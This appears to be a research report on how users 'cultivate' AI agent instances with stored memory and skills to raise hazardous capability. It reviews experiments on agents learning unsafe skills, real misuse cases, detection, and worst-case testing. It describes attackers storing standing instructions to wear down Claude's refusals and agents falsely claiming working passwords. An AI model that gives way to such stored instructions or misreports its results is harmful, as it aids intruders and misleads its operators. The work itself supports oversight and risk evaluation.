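Their benchmark has 525 tasks in 25 episodes of 21. Within an episode, the agent gets three malicious tasks, then three related harmless ones, and keeps alternating until it has done nine of each. It updates its skill library after every three tasks. The experimenters then clear everything except the library and give the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. They tested four agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and two agents with public code, Hermes and OpenClaw) with five published methods for writing skills. They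 also tested Hermes with its built-in method, for 21 combinations in all.

All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills. In the new session, 19 retrieved one and 15 did harm, or 14 according to a second judge model. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so the malicious tasks caused nearly all of the harm.

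The other six combinations held unsafe skills but did no harm in the new session. A tester who gave them only ordinary work would have passed them, because a general test can miss a skill it never calls up. With OpenClaw, the SkillOpt method produced unsafe skills applicable to a wide range of tasks, but the agent never retrieved one in the new session.

Someone who cultivates an instance wants the agent to get better at malicious tasks and has little interest in whether it does harm during harmless ones. The completion rate on malicious tasks rose in 17 of the 21 combinations. The table gives the percentage of these tasks that each agent completed, without learning and with each method.

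| Agent | No learning | EvoSkill | AutoSkill | SkillsVote | SkillOpt | SkillClaw | Built-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 56.0 | 80.4 | 59.1 | 56.4 | 58.7 | 51.6 | – |
| Codex | 65.3 | 70.7 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 56.4 | 60.4 | – |
| Hermes | 43.6 | 83.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 45.3 | 72.4 |
| OpenClaw | 44.0 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 46.7 | – |

The changes range from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 40, with a median rise of about 5. Three of the 17 increases amount to four tasks or fewer out of 225. But the first three malicious tasks of each episode came before any skill existed, so the averages probably understate the effect on the other six.

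EvoSkill stands out, with an average rise of 25 points. It writes skills in response to failures, and the experimenters counted an uncompleted malicious task as a failure, so its feedback favoured harm, as a cultivator's would. This may explain the rise, but the methods differ in many other ways, and some of the others also received such feedback.

The completion rate depends on both willingness and competence, and Mao and colleagues don't separate the two. All four agents ran on a single mid-tier model, MiniMax-M2.7, so "Claude Code" and "Codex" in the table refer to the software around the model. The numbers don't describe those products running on their makers' own models. A stronger model might write better skills, but it might also refuse more of the tasks it would learn them from.

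In two combinations that Mao and colleagues examined more closely, harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after the first three, and then only to 41.3% after all nine. If real instances behave similarly, one could change substantially in a day, between monthly reassessments.

### Checking skills as the agent writes them

To reduce the harm, Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, which checks a skill when the agent writes it and again when a later task retrieves it. At the first check, a model scores the skill's risk and marks the unsafe passages, and a second model deletes or narrows those passages without adding anything. At retrieval, SafeEvolve ranks skills by usefulness and risk, and retires a skill once enough harmful outcomes have followed its use.

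They tested this on OpenClaw with two of the skill-writing methods. The share of new-session tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill fell from 35.3% to 8.7%, and the harm rate fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The agent also completed fewer of the harmless tasks in the new session, 40.7% instead of 53.3%. A variant called SafeEvolve-UP accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks. With this variant, the agent completed 52.0% of the harmless tasks, and the harm rate was 5.3%, slightly higher than without this check.

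SafeEvolve did much less to stop the malicious tasks themselves. The agent completed 70.4% of them without the checks and 66.0% with them. Since OpenClaw completed 44.0% with no learning, SafeEvolve removed only about a sixth of the increase from learning. Mao and colleagues also tried three alternatives, which left the rate between 66.9% and 68.9%. They built SafeEvolve to stop an old malicious task from harming a later, innocent user, but in cultivation the earlier and later tasks come from the same person.

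A human reviewer might not do better. When a judge model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, most methods averaged close to 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

It is also unclear how long such repairs last. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found that most research deals with how harmful content enters an agent's memory, how it becomes active and how to contain it immediately. It found little evidence on whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning.

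### Willingness can grow through ordinary work

An agent can become more willing to do harm without anyone teaching it to. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent complete three rounds of ordinary software repairs and save strategies from them for later use. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the repairs and 54.4% afterward, when it could use its saved strategies.

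The share of requests on which the agent succeeded in doing harm rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It stopped refusing about 45% of the requests but succeeded on less than half of those. This is strong evidence that the agent became more willing to comply, but it can't show whether competence changed, because the agent had refused nearly everything beforehand and so had no earlier performance to compare.

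Shao and colleagues found similar declines when agents changed their weights. In every case the researchers tested, models became less safe after training on tasks they had created themselves, and in a longer run the decline was gradual. When the researchers gave leading models records of past cases as memory, the models often copied whatever had earned good ratings, even when this went against the interests of the customer or the company. In one scenario, a service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for.

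In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, harmless tasks led to almost no harm in the new session, but that session contained only harmless requests, whereas Shao and colleagues asked for something harmful. Both results can be true, because ordinary work may leave an agent's behaviour unchanged until somebody makes a harmful request. An honest programmer's instance could therefore fail a refusal test at reassessment, just as a cultivated one would.

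*EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three kinds of attempt to make agents store harmful skills succeeded 43.5%, 54.6% and 49.9% of the time. These results are evidence of willingness and persistence, but not of greater competence.

### Competence gains are often small and unstable

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested two established memory methods on web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory saves procedures from successful tasks, and ReasoningBank saves more general lessons from successes and failures. Most of the tests used GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The tasks were harmless, so the results concern competence.

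On WebArena's 812 tasks, the agent succeeded 54.8% of the time without memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank, a gain that is not statistically significant over three runs (p = 0.23). Agent Workflow Memory lowered the success rate by 0.7 points. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank also lowered it, by 4.5 points. The usual order runs roughly from easy to hard, probably because the benchmark's makers happened to write the tasks that way, and this order had been helping the memory methods.

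Memory also made the results less predictable, increasing the spread between identical runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Ye and colleagues explain that an early lucky or unlucky result is stored in memory and then affects every later task.

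If identical runs of an agent without memory can differ by 4.4 points, testers can't tell from a single run whether a difference of that size comes from an instance's adapted state. Six of the 17 increases in malicious-task completion that Mao and colleagues found are smaller than 4.4 points, though they used different tasks and a different model.

Ye and colleagues read the stored notes to find out what had gone wrong. Many were plausible but useless, such as repeated advice to use programming interfaces when the agent could only operate a browser. The researchers recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling by giving the model that wrote the notes a clearer description of the environment, detailed grading criteria and more feedback.

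They also found that memory helps less when the agent is already good. In the original ReasoningBank experiments, memory raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 684 WebArena tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%. The newer agent reached 55.3% on those tasks without memory. This is one reason to doubt that the 40% gain that Wei and colleagues reported would recur with a stronger model on the same puzzles.

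Stronger models do learn when the tasks contain something they could not have known in advance. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains such tasks in six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels and scores higher if it uses fewer queries. A system that works out the labels early can answer later questions with fewer queries, but the database changes halfway through, which makes some of what the system has learned wrong.

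To separate learning from prior ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system with and without its accumulated experience. Their normalised gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without}}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible one. A value of 1 would mean that experience had closed the whole gap between the system's starting performance and a perfect score.

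The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window and no special memory, scored 25.4%. The same model with a notepad for its own notes scored 18.2%. ACE, a dedicated memory system, scored 8.6% and was the most expensive to run. Agents often held on to early mistakes even when feedback showed they were wrong.

*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares saved skills with plain context more directly. It has 100 linked tasks of increasing difficulty in each of five fields. Working through the tasks in sequence generally improved performance, but the gains varied widely by model and field. On average, saved skills did about as well as keeping the earlier work in context. They helped most with repeatable procedures and exact outputs, and network intrusion involves a good deal of both. Weaker models tended to accumulate large, fragmented collections of narrow skills.

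Results on both benchmarks suggest that much of the improvement comes from having recent work in the model's context. A user who wants to keep the gain therefore has to either rely on the less effective methods, which carry over between sessions, or keep one very long session going.

The measure that Asawa and colleagues use also works for the success rates in the other studies, so the competence gains can be compared on one scale.

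| Setting | Success without stored experience | Success with it | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, new workflow on hacking puzzles | 55% | 63% | 19% |
| Asawa and colleagues, best system in six fields | varies | varies | 25% |
| ReasoningBank with Gemini 2.5 Pro, original result | 46.7% | 53.9% | 14% |
| Ye and colleagues, ReasoningBank in the usual order | 54.8% | 56.3% | 3% |
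| Ye and colleagues, ReasoningBank in shuffled order | 54.8% | 50.3% | −10% |

Only the first row involves a hazardous task. In *Learning on the Job*, the agent that received corrections likewise solved only about a quarter of the tasks that the baseline had failed.

### What a determined user could do better

In most of these experiments, the agents took tasks in whatever order they came and wrote their own notes. A cultivator can instead start with easy tasks, and task order alone accounted for 6 points in the WebArena results. A cultivator can also correct the agent after each task, which helped considerably in *Learning on the Job*. Someone who works against one organisation's network also meets the same machines and conventions repeatedly, the kind of hidden regularity that Asawa and colleagues built into their tasks.

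Instability is less of an obstacle to a cultivator than to a company. A company needs its agents to be reliable across thousands of customers, while a cultivator needs one good instance and can discard the failures. On WebArena's map tasks, the best and worst of three runs with ReasoningBank differed by 8.3 points, compared with 2.8 without memory, though some of that difference is luck in the scoring. A few instances can therefore improve a good deal even when the average gain is near zero.

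Modest gains can also compound over a long job. Suppose an intrusion has ten steps, the agent has a 70% chance of succeeding at each, and one failure ends the attempt. The job succeeds 2.8% of the time. If stored experience prevents a fifth of the failures at every step, raising the success rate per step from 70% to 76%, the job succeeds 6.4% of the time, more than twice as often. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent can't retry them, so it only illustrates how a small improvement in a test score could matter more in practice.

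Cultivators also have disadvantages. Wei and colleagues gave their agent a perfect signal of success, and Ye and colleagues gave theirs the true result of every task. A real intruder often won't know why an attempt failed, and each failure may alert the defenders. Hosted products also refuse some tasks the agent would need to practise.

None of these experiments comes close to six months of work on one hazard with an expert correcting the agent. The longest ran for hundreds of tasks. Over a longer period, the gains may not keep growing at their early rate. The hacking agent's workflow stopped improving after two revisions, and most of the rise in carried-over harm that Mao and colleagues saw had already appeared after the first three malicious tasks.

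## Have users been caught doing this, and how were they found?

Investigators have caught several users who kept instructions, memory or skills in an AI agent to help with hacking, espionage or propaganda. In the cases where published accounts explain the discovery, someone sent a tip, a monitor detected the activity, or the user was careless. None of the accounts mentions a random sample. Nobody reports testing one of these instances with and without the stored material, so the accounts don't show how much it helped.

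### Standing instructions in a project file

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that this affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. A project file lasted between sessions and gave Claude Code the same background every time. It contained the criminal's preferred methods, rules for choosing targets, and material that made the model more likely to cooperate.

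The material about cooperation affected Claude Code's willingness to help. The stored methods could in principle have made it more competent, but the criminal already knew them, so writing them down mostly avoided having to repeat them. Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide" and reports that Claude Code still decided how to get into networks and which data to take. It did so with abilities the released system already had.

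A similar file played a part in intrusions into Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, investigated them and published a technical report on 10 April 2026. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* reproduces its figures of 1,088 prompts from the attacker, 5,317 commands that AI carried out, and 34 sessions on the victims' systems. The ratio of about five commands per prompt shows how much work the attacker delegated. It doesn't show that stored material made the agent better, since a fresh copy of Claude Code also carries out many commands per request.

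The Finnish technology outlet ETN, summarising a report by the security company Check Point, writes that Claude at first refused to take part. The attacker then stored instructions in a file that every later session loaded. This suggests the file was mainly meant to make Claude more willing to help. It seems to have worked only partly, since Claude went on refusing some demands after the campaign was under way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026).

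Other material the attackers kept is more likely to have added competence. Gambit recovered more than 400 attack scripts. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* describes a 17,550-line program that used an OpenAI model to turn data from 305 internal servers into 2,597 reports, which the attackers then gave to Claude. Such reports could make an instance much more effective against those agencies without raising its score on a general hacking test.

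The extent of the theft is disputed. Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute told reporters they had found no sign of a breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. The misuse itself has better support, because Anthropic confirmed it had investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts.

### Tools, campaign memory and skills

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group built software that divided each attack into small tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude Code, and connected those copies to hacking tools. Most of the tools were freely available, and the group's own code mainly made them work together.

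The system recorded what it had found, which passwords it had collected and how far each attack had got, so an attack could resume days later or pass to another operator. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

This probably added competence, because an agent that can run tools and resume its work can finish jobs that a single session can't. But much of it came from the surrounding software, not the agent's notes. The notes were also unreliable, because Claude sometimes claimed to have working passwords when it didn't, so the operators had to check its results.

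Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes closer matches to cultivation among the operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations. They saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions from one session to the next. For research into software flaws, they also built up a knowledge base that their agents used to guess where a product might be weak. The agents then tested their guesses on copies of the product in the group's own laboratory and revised their work until something succeeded.

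That arrangement gave the agents clear feedback, which many real intruders lack. The group used one workflow to find more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, but the same model might have found most of them with the same laboratory and an empty knowledge base. Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm an actor causes with AI compared with no AI, so its discussion of uplift doesn't isolate what the stored material added.

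In a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, people intervened mainly to edit the agent's skills when a workflow needed refining. Such editing is cultivation in the strict sense, though the report doesn't measure how much it improved the agent.

Propaganda operations kept their saved material for longer, but it probably added less to what the AI could do. An operation that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates used one file of doctrine across hundreds of sessions. A network linked to an Iranian opposition group kept memory files of approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. One member also loaded the movement's founding doctrine so that others could reuse it. Files like these keep the output consistent and on message, but the released system could already write political text without them. The saved rules may have helped with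 running the accounts.

### Fourteen companies breached with little cultivation

In June 2026, researchers at OALABS published an analysis of more than 1,000 agent sessions belonging to an attacker who had breached at least 14 companies. He did most of the hacking with Claude Code and also used Codex. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that he often typed only vague requests like "recon this". The agent found exposed services, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data.

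He doesn't seem to have built up much. He was using a copy of Claude Code stolen from a software developer, and he had other stolen copies in storage. If a provider had picked that account for reassessment, it would have been testing an honest customer's account, while the intruder's files were on a different machine.

This case weakens the argument that cultivation makes an instance dangerous. The attacker reached nearly as many organisations as the extortionist of 2025 reportedly did, and almost all of the instance's competence came from the system as released. The comparison is rough because the two attackers had different targets and probably used different versions of the model. The logs also contain no evidence that he made any money. Still, reassessors looking only for unusual adapted states would have had little reason to examine this one closely.

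Refusals would also have been a poor warning, because they were rare. Across the 1,000 sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, together about one per hundred.

### What separated the most dangerous accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

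Technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation. The number of attack techniques had a similar correlation, 0.27, and scores did not differ measurably between people using the chat interface, the programming interface or a coding agent. The type of task people requested was a better predictor. The 54 accounts that used the model for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network) averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

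The espionage group of 2025 scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used even more. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's higher score to its *scaffolding*, the code and tools around the model that let it move from one stage of an attack to the next with little human help. They expect scaffolding to become the main thing that distinguishes dangerous actors as more people learn to use AI for individual techniques.

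If the researchers are right, what a user builds around a model can matter more than the user's own skill, which is the main reason to worry about cultivation. But the evidence is thin. It comes largely from one group, and the researchers couldn't compare scaffolding consistently across all 832 accounts because the standard catalogue of attack techniques they used has no entry for it. They didn't separate memory and skills from other software either. The score also counts the model's contribution to the harm, so a system in which AI does most of the work will tend to score highly.

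### How the cases came to light

| Case | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Anthropic doesn't say |
| Espionage with a custom framework, 2025 | The sustained activity triggered detection at Anthropic |
| Mexican government agencies, 2025–26 | Gambit Security made the claims that Anthropic then investigated |
| Chinese-speaking and Russian espionage groups, 2026 | Anthropic doesn't say |
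| Nine propaganda operations, 2026 | Anthropic's own investigations in five cases, its internal detections in two, outside tips in two |
| Fourteen companies, 2026 | The owner of a server found the intruder and copied his files |

One of the two tips came from OpenAI, which had noticed repeat offenders on its own platform. The other came from a group that investigates Russian influence in Africa.

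When the accounts give a specific trigger for an investigation, it is something the user did or a trace left on somebody else's system. Investigators seem to have read the stored files afterwards. The successes so far came from methods other than testing what an instance could do. Random tests might also have found these users, but no provider has reported trying them.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The company banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. Such a return would be a particular problem with a cultivated instance, because closing an account doesn't delete files the user keeps elsewhere.

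Anthropic has also searched more systematically, though not at random. It examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. Such a search can provide some information about the group it covers, but its findings can't be generalized to all customers.

### The users nobody has found

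A list of known cases includes only those that somebody detected, so it can't show how many others exist. If investigators have found ten cultivated instances, the total is about 11 if they catch nine out of ten, but about 1,000 if they catch one in a hundred. Known cases show that prevalence is above zero and give a minimum, but they can't provide the estimate that the sampling calculations need.

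Published reports also leave out some of the detected cases. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the techniques, and Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel. The published cases therefore probably exaggerate how elaborate the average misuse is, but they may understate how careful the best-hidden users are.

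Providers are also more likely to catch some kinds of user than others. The espionage group sent thousands of requests at its peak, several per second. The attacker of June 2026 ran his agents on someone else's server, and once asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it. A patient user who works with one instance at an ordinary pace, on his own computer, would do none of these things. Providers also don't see what happens on private hardware. Anthropic banned a contractor who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban didn't affect it.

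The increase in the number of cases is ambiguous for the same reason. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reported another case in October. In the study of 832 accounts, the share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues believe that uses really are becoming more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

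Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two separate searches. If a provider found 40 cultivated instances and outside firms found 20, with 10 on both lists, the estimated total would be $40 \times 20 / 10 = 80$. The two lists together would contain 50, leaving about 30 unfound. No one has published overlapping lists like these for AI misuse. The method also assumes that the searches are independent, but here both would find noisy and careless users most easily, which would enlarge the overlap and make the estimate too low.

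## What can worst-case testing settle without finding the cultivated instances?

Worst-case testing might make it unnecessary to find users who are cultivating instances undetected. Testers cultivate their own instances and make them as competent at a hazardous task as a stated budget allows. If the testers have more money, time and skill than any plausible user and still can't get an instance past a danger threshold, no user's instance is past it either, however many users are trying. The conclusion would also cover models on private hardware, which no provider can sample.

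### The testers' best instance and the best possible one

Let $M(B)$ be the highest hazardous competence that anyone could reach from the released system with cultivation budget $B$. A larger budget can't lower this maximum, so any user with a budget of at most $B$ has an instance with competence $c \le M(B)$. If $M(B)$ is below the danger threshold $T$, so is $c$.

The trouble is that testers never observe $M(B)$. They observe $\hat C$, the competence of the best instance they managed to build, and all they know is that $\hat C \le M(B)$. Their failure gives a lower limit on a quantity for which the argument needs an upper one. To close the gap they have to add a margin $m$ for whatever they missed, and claim that

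$$M(B) \le \hat C + m < T.$$

Suppose the released system solves 40% of a set of hazardous tasks, the threshold is 70%, and the testers get an instance to 52%. The bound holds unless a better cultivator could have added another 18 points, one and a half times the testers' 12-point gain. It may be reasonable to bet that no one could. If the testers had reached 68%, the margin would be 2 points, less than the 7.8-point difference between identical runs of an agent with memory in the web-browsing experiments by Ye and colleagues. So the argument is useful mainly when the testers end up far below the threshold.

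A success is much easier to interpret than a failure. If two testers get an instance past the threshold in two weeks for a few hundred dollars, users with the same means can do it too. That makes the search for cultivated instances worthwhile, though it doesn't show how many users have created one. The testers also now have known cultivated instances, on which they can measure the sensitivity of any test or flag.

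### What users may have that testers lack

Money is the easiest advantage for testers to secure, at least against private individuals, because a developer can spend more on computing than almost any customer. But a state can match that spending, and Anthropic believes a state sponsored at least one of the groups it has caught.

Time is harder to provide, because a developer that wants an answer before release can't wait six months for an instance to mature. Testers can run many instances at once, but a hundred instances with two days of experience each aren't equivalent to one with 200 days, because later lessons build on earlier ones.

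Whether testers have enough expertise depends on the threshold. Some thresholds concern what a system lets a novice do, and a team of specialists can safely claim to know more than a novice. When a threshold concerns what the system lets an expert do, the user may know more about one narrow subject than anyone on the testing team, and so give the system better corrections.

Private data may be the most serious gap. The attackers of the Mexican agencies had reports on the agencies' own servers, and testers have no legitimate way to collect such material about a real victim. This information can matter a great deal. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when it had a relevant textbook or paper in its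 context. Testers can partly compensate by building a simulated organisation, with its own machines and habits, and letting their instances learn about it. They could then estimate how much knowledge of a target helps, though a real target may have weaknesses that nobody thought to simulate.

Users can also pool their work. If they pass skills to one another, each user starts where the last one stopped, and testers must exceed the combined budget of everyone who contributed.

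Testers will never try more than a tiny fraction of the possible adapted states. An instance that holds 50 skills from a library of 1,000 can hold any of about $10^{85}$ combinations, not counting differences in memories or the order of learning. But users face the same space and also have to search it by keeping what works, so testers only need to search as well as the best user. If thousands of users search, some will be lucky, and the bound has to hold for the luckiest of them.

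### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the fullest published worst-case test of this sort. Before gpt-oss was released, they tried to find out how much harm an attacker could do with it. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and alter its weights, and its developer can't take it back after release. Wallace and colleagues argue that earlier open-weight releases relied on how often the released model refused unsafe requests, although an attacker with the weights can train the refusals away.

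Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by rewards), the ability to collect data on hazardous subjects, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's most effective internal training methods on the larger gpt-oss model, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

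They first removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its scores on general science questions. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

For biology, they gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on public and internal question sets, some of which they had built with outside specialists. They also had another OpenAI model insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, because it trailed human experts most on this task. The training raised many scores substantially. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. On finding errors in protocols, the retrained model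 stayed below the experts' 54% despite the special training.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biological improvement to removing refusals and adding a browser. Neither change offered much in cybersecurity, because the released model never refused their tests and browsing hardly helped. They trained on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. The score on those rose slightly, but by less than the statistical uncertainty. In five simulated networks, where an agent has to chain many steps together, every model they tested failed every time unless it had hints.

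They then tried three further ways to raise the cybersecurity score, including training on another model's successful solutions. None added more than four percentage points. Extrapolating from repeated attempts, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws on his own machine could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably couldn't. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as mismanaging time or giving up too early, and more practice at hacking did little to fix these problems.

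### How strong a bound this gives

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with a danger threshold indirectly, by way of o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already placed below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the document that defines its danger thresholds. The retrained model scored below o3 in cybersecurity. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and scored lower on the other three, and it did about as well as o3 on four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. If o3 is below the threshold and the worst version of gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, that version is below the threshold too.

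The safety margin is the gap between o3's capabilities and OpenAI's High capability threshold. This gap is described as large in cybersecurity. It was probably smaller in biology, since OpenAI had started treating a different system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025.

Wallace and colleagues also argued that the release added little to what other open models already offered. They hadn't given those models the same malicious training as gpt-oss. This difference would tend to make gpt-oss look worse by comparison, so their conclusion is on the cautious side. But it is a different claim from a bound, because a model may add little to what is available while everything available creeps towards a threshold, as they also warn.

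They list reasons they may have missed the maximum. Their training data were fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their agents had only basic tools, whereas earlier research got better results with software that helps an agent keep track of its state and delegate subtasks. This last gap matters most for cultivation because the purpose of memory and skills is to keep track of what has happened.

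A million dollars of retraining probably exceeds anything a user could do with text files in many cases, but not in all. In the small hacking experiment by Wei and colleagues, a stored workflow reduced the number of failures on new puzzles, while retraining left it about the same. Retraining can improve a model's general skill, whereas a store can hold the layout of one particular network. A team that has tested only retrained weights hasn't yet bounded the gain from stored material.

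### What developers have published since

Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model for which anyone had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. These tests have no standard procedure. Results depend on the training data, the learning rate, the number of steps and the algorithm, and trying every combination would cost too much. Nobody yet knows which combinations a tester can safely skip, so a developer could pick a weak attack, watch it fail, and report that the model is robust.

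The idea has spread to models trained on biological data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes an adversary who may fine-tune the weights on public datasets.

Meta assessed Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from August 2026 that runs on a good home computer, differently. According to the copy of Meta's model card in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the company tested the model on biology and chemistry benchmarks. It inferred the cybersecurity risk level from that of Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model already rated moderate risk or lower. The card doesn't mention adversarial fine-tuning and refers readers to a separate report for its methods.

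This inference is also a bounding argument, with a stronger model in place of a testing team. It takes little work and is sensible for the model as released. It covers a modified version only if the modification can't raise Glimmer above the level at which Meta tested Spark. Worst-case testing also has no substitute for Glimmer, because the model works with OpenClaw and Hermes, two of the agents that learned unsafe skills in the experiments by Mao and colleagues, and a copy that runs at home is outside any provider's sampling frame.

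### How a cultivation experiment would run

To bound the gain from memory, skills and feedback, testers would have to cultivate instances as a user does, for long enough to make a difference. Apparently no one has published an experiment that did this over months on a hazardous task, but the components of such an experiment are familiar.

The testers should set a budget in advance, for example three months, 400 hours of expert time, $100,000 of computing, and the same access as a paying customer. Otherwise they could stop whenever they got a result they liked. They would then cultivate perhaps twenty instances over many sessions, in an isolated network with practice targets. They would vary whether an instance begins with easy or hard tasks, and whether it gets an expert's corrections or writes its own notes.

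Every two weeks, say, the testers would give a frozen copy of each instance tasks that no instance has practised. These tasks have to be new in substance. Wallace and colleagues found that an agent with a browser could look up solutions to published puzzles, so they blocked the websites that had the solutions.

The uncultivated control should get as many attempts and as much computing per task as the cultivated instance, because repetition alone accounted for most of the improvement that Wei and colleagues measured. A second control that has done three months of ordinary work would show how much of the change comes from use alone. Running the stored files on a version of the model without refusal training would separate competence from willingness to comply.

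A bound depends on the best of the twenty instances, not their average. But choosing the best instance by its score on a noisy test overstates its ability. If all twenty were equally good and the test had random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 5.6 points above the average. So the testers should retest the top scorer on fresh tasks and report that second score.

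They should go on until the gains level off, and this is the step where it is easiest to fool oneself. Suppose the best instance scores 40% at the start, 50% after one month and 55% after two. The monthly gain has halved, so a natural guess is that it will keep halving:

$$c(t) = 60 - 20 \cdot 2^{-t},$$

with $t$ in months and $c$ in per cent. This curve never exceeds 60%. But a curve that rises for ever at a slowing pace fits the same three points:

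$$c(t) = 40 + 10.4\,\ln(1+1.62\,t).$$

After three months the two predict 57.5% and 58.4%, and no realistic test could tell them apart. After ten months they predict 60% and about 70%. If the danger threshold is 65%, one of them supports the bound and the other refutes it. The testers can't settle this by extrapolation, so they have to keep testing for at least as long as the users they want to cover.

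Even a real plateau could mean either that the instance has reached the limit of what stored experience can add or that the testers have run out of ideas. Giving the instance to a new team with a new budget would help distinguish the two. If the score still doesn't move, the case for a limit is stronger.

Worst-case testing is harder for hazards with slow feedback. In biology, an agent would have to learn from question sets and predictions that stand in for laboratory work, so the testers would bound only its score on those substitutes. For any hazard, a successful experiment also produces something dangerous. Wallace and colleagues kept their retrained weights private, and testers would likewise have to guard a store of hazardous skills, which would be easy to copy because text files are small.

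### Trajectory sandboxes and what could defeat them

Pacchiardi and colleagues offer the most developed proposal for such an experiment. They want evaluators to build *trajectory elicitation sandboxes*, controlled environments in which a learning system goes through long series of interactions, with many sessions in parallel. Evaluators can script the inputs, have simulated users react to the system's outputs, or let the system choose its next task. Feedback can come from fixed rules, from real or simulated people, or from the system's own reflection. At intervals, the sandbox pauses learning and measures abilities and tendencies to track how each instance changes over time.

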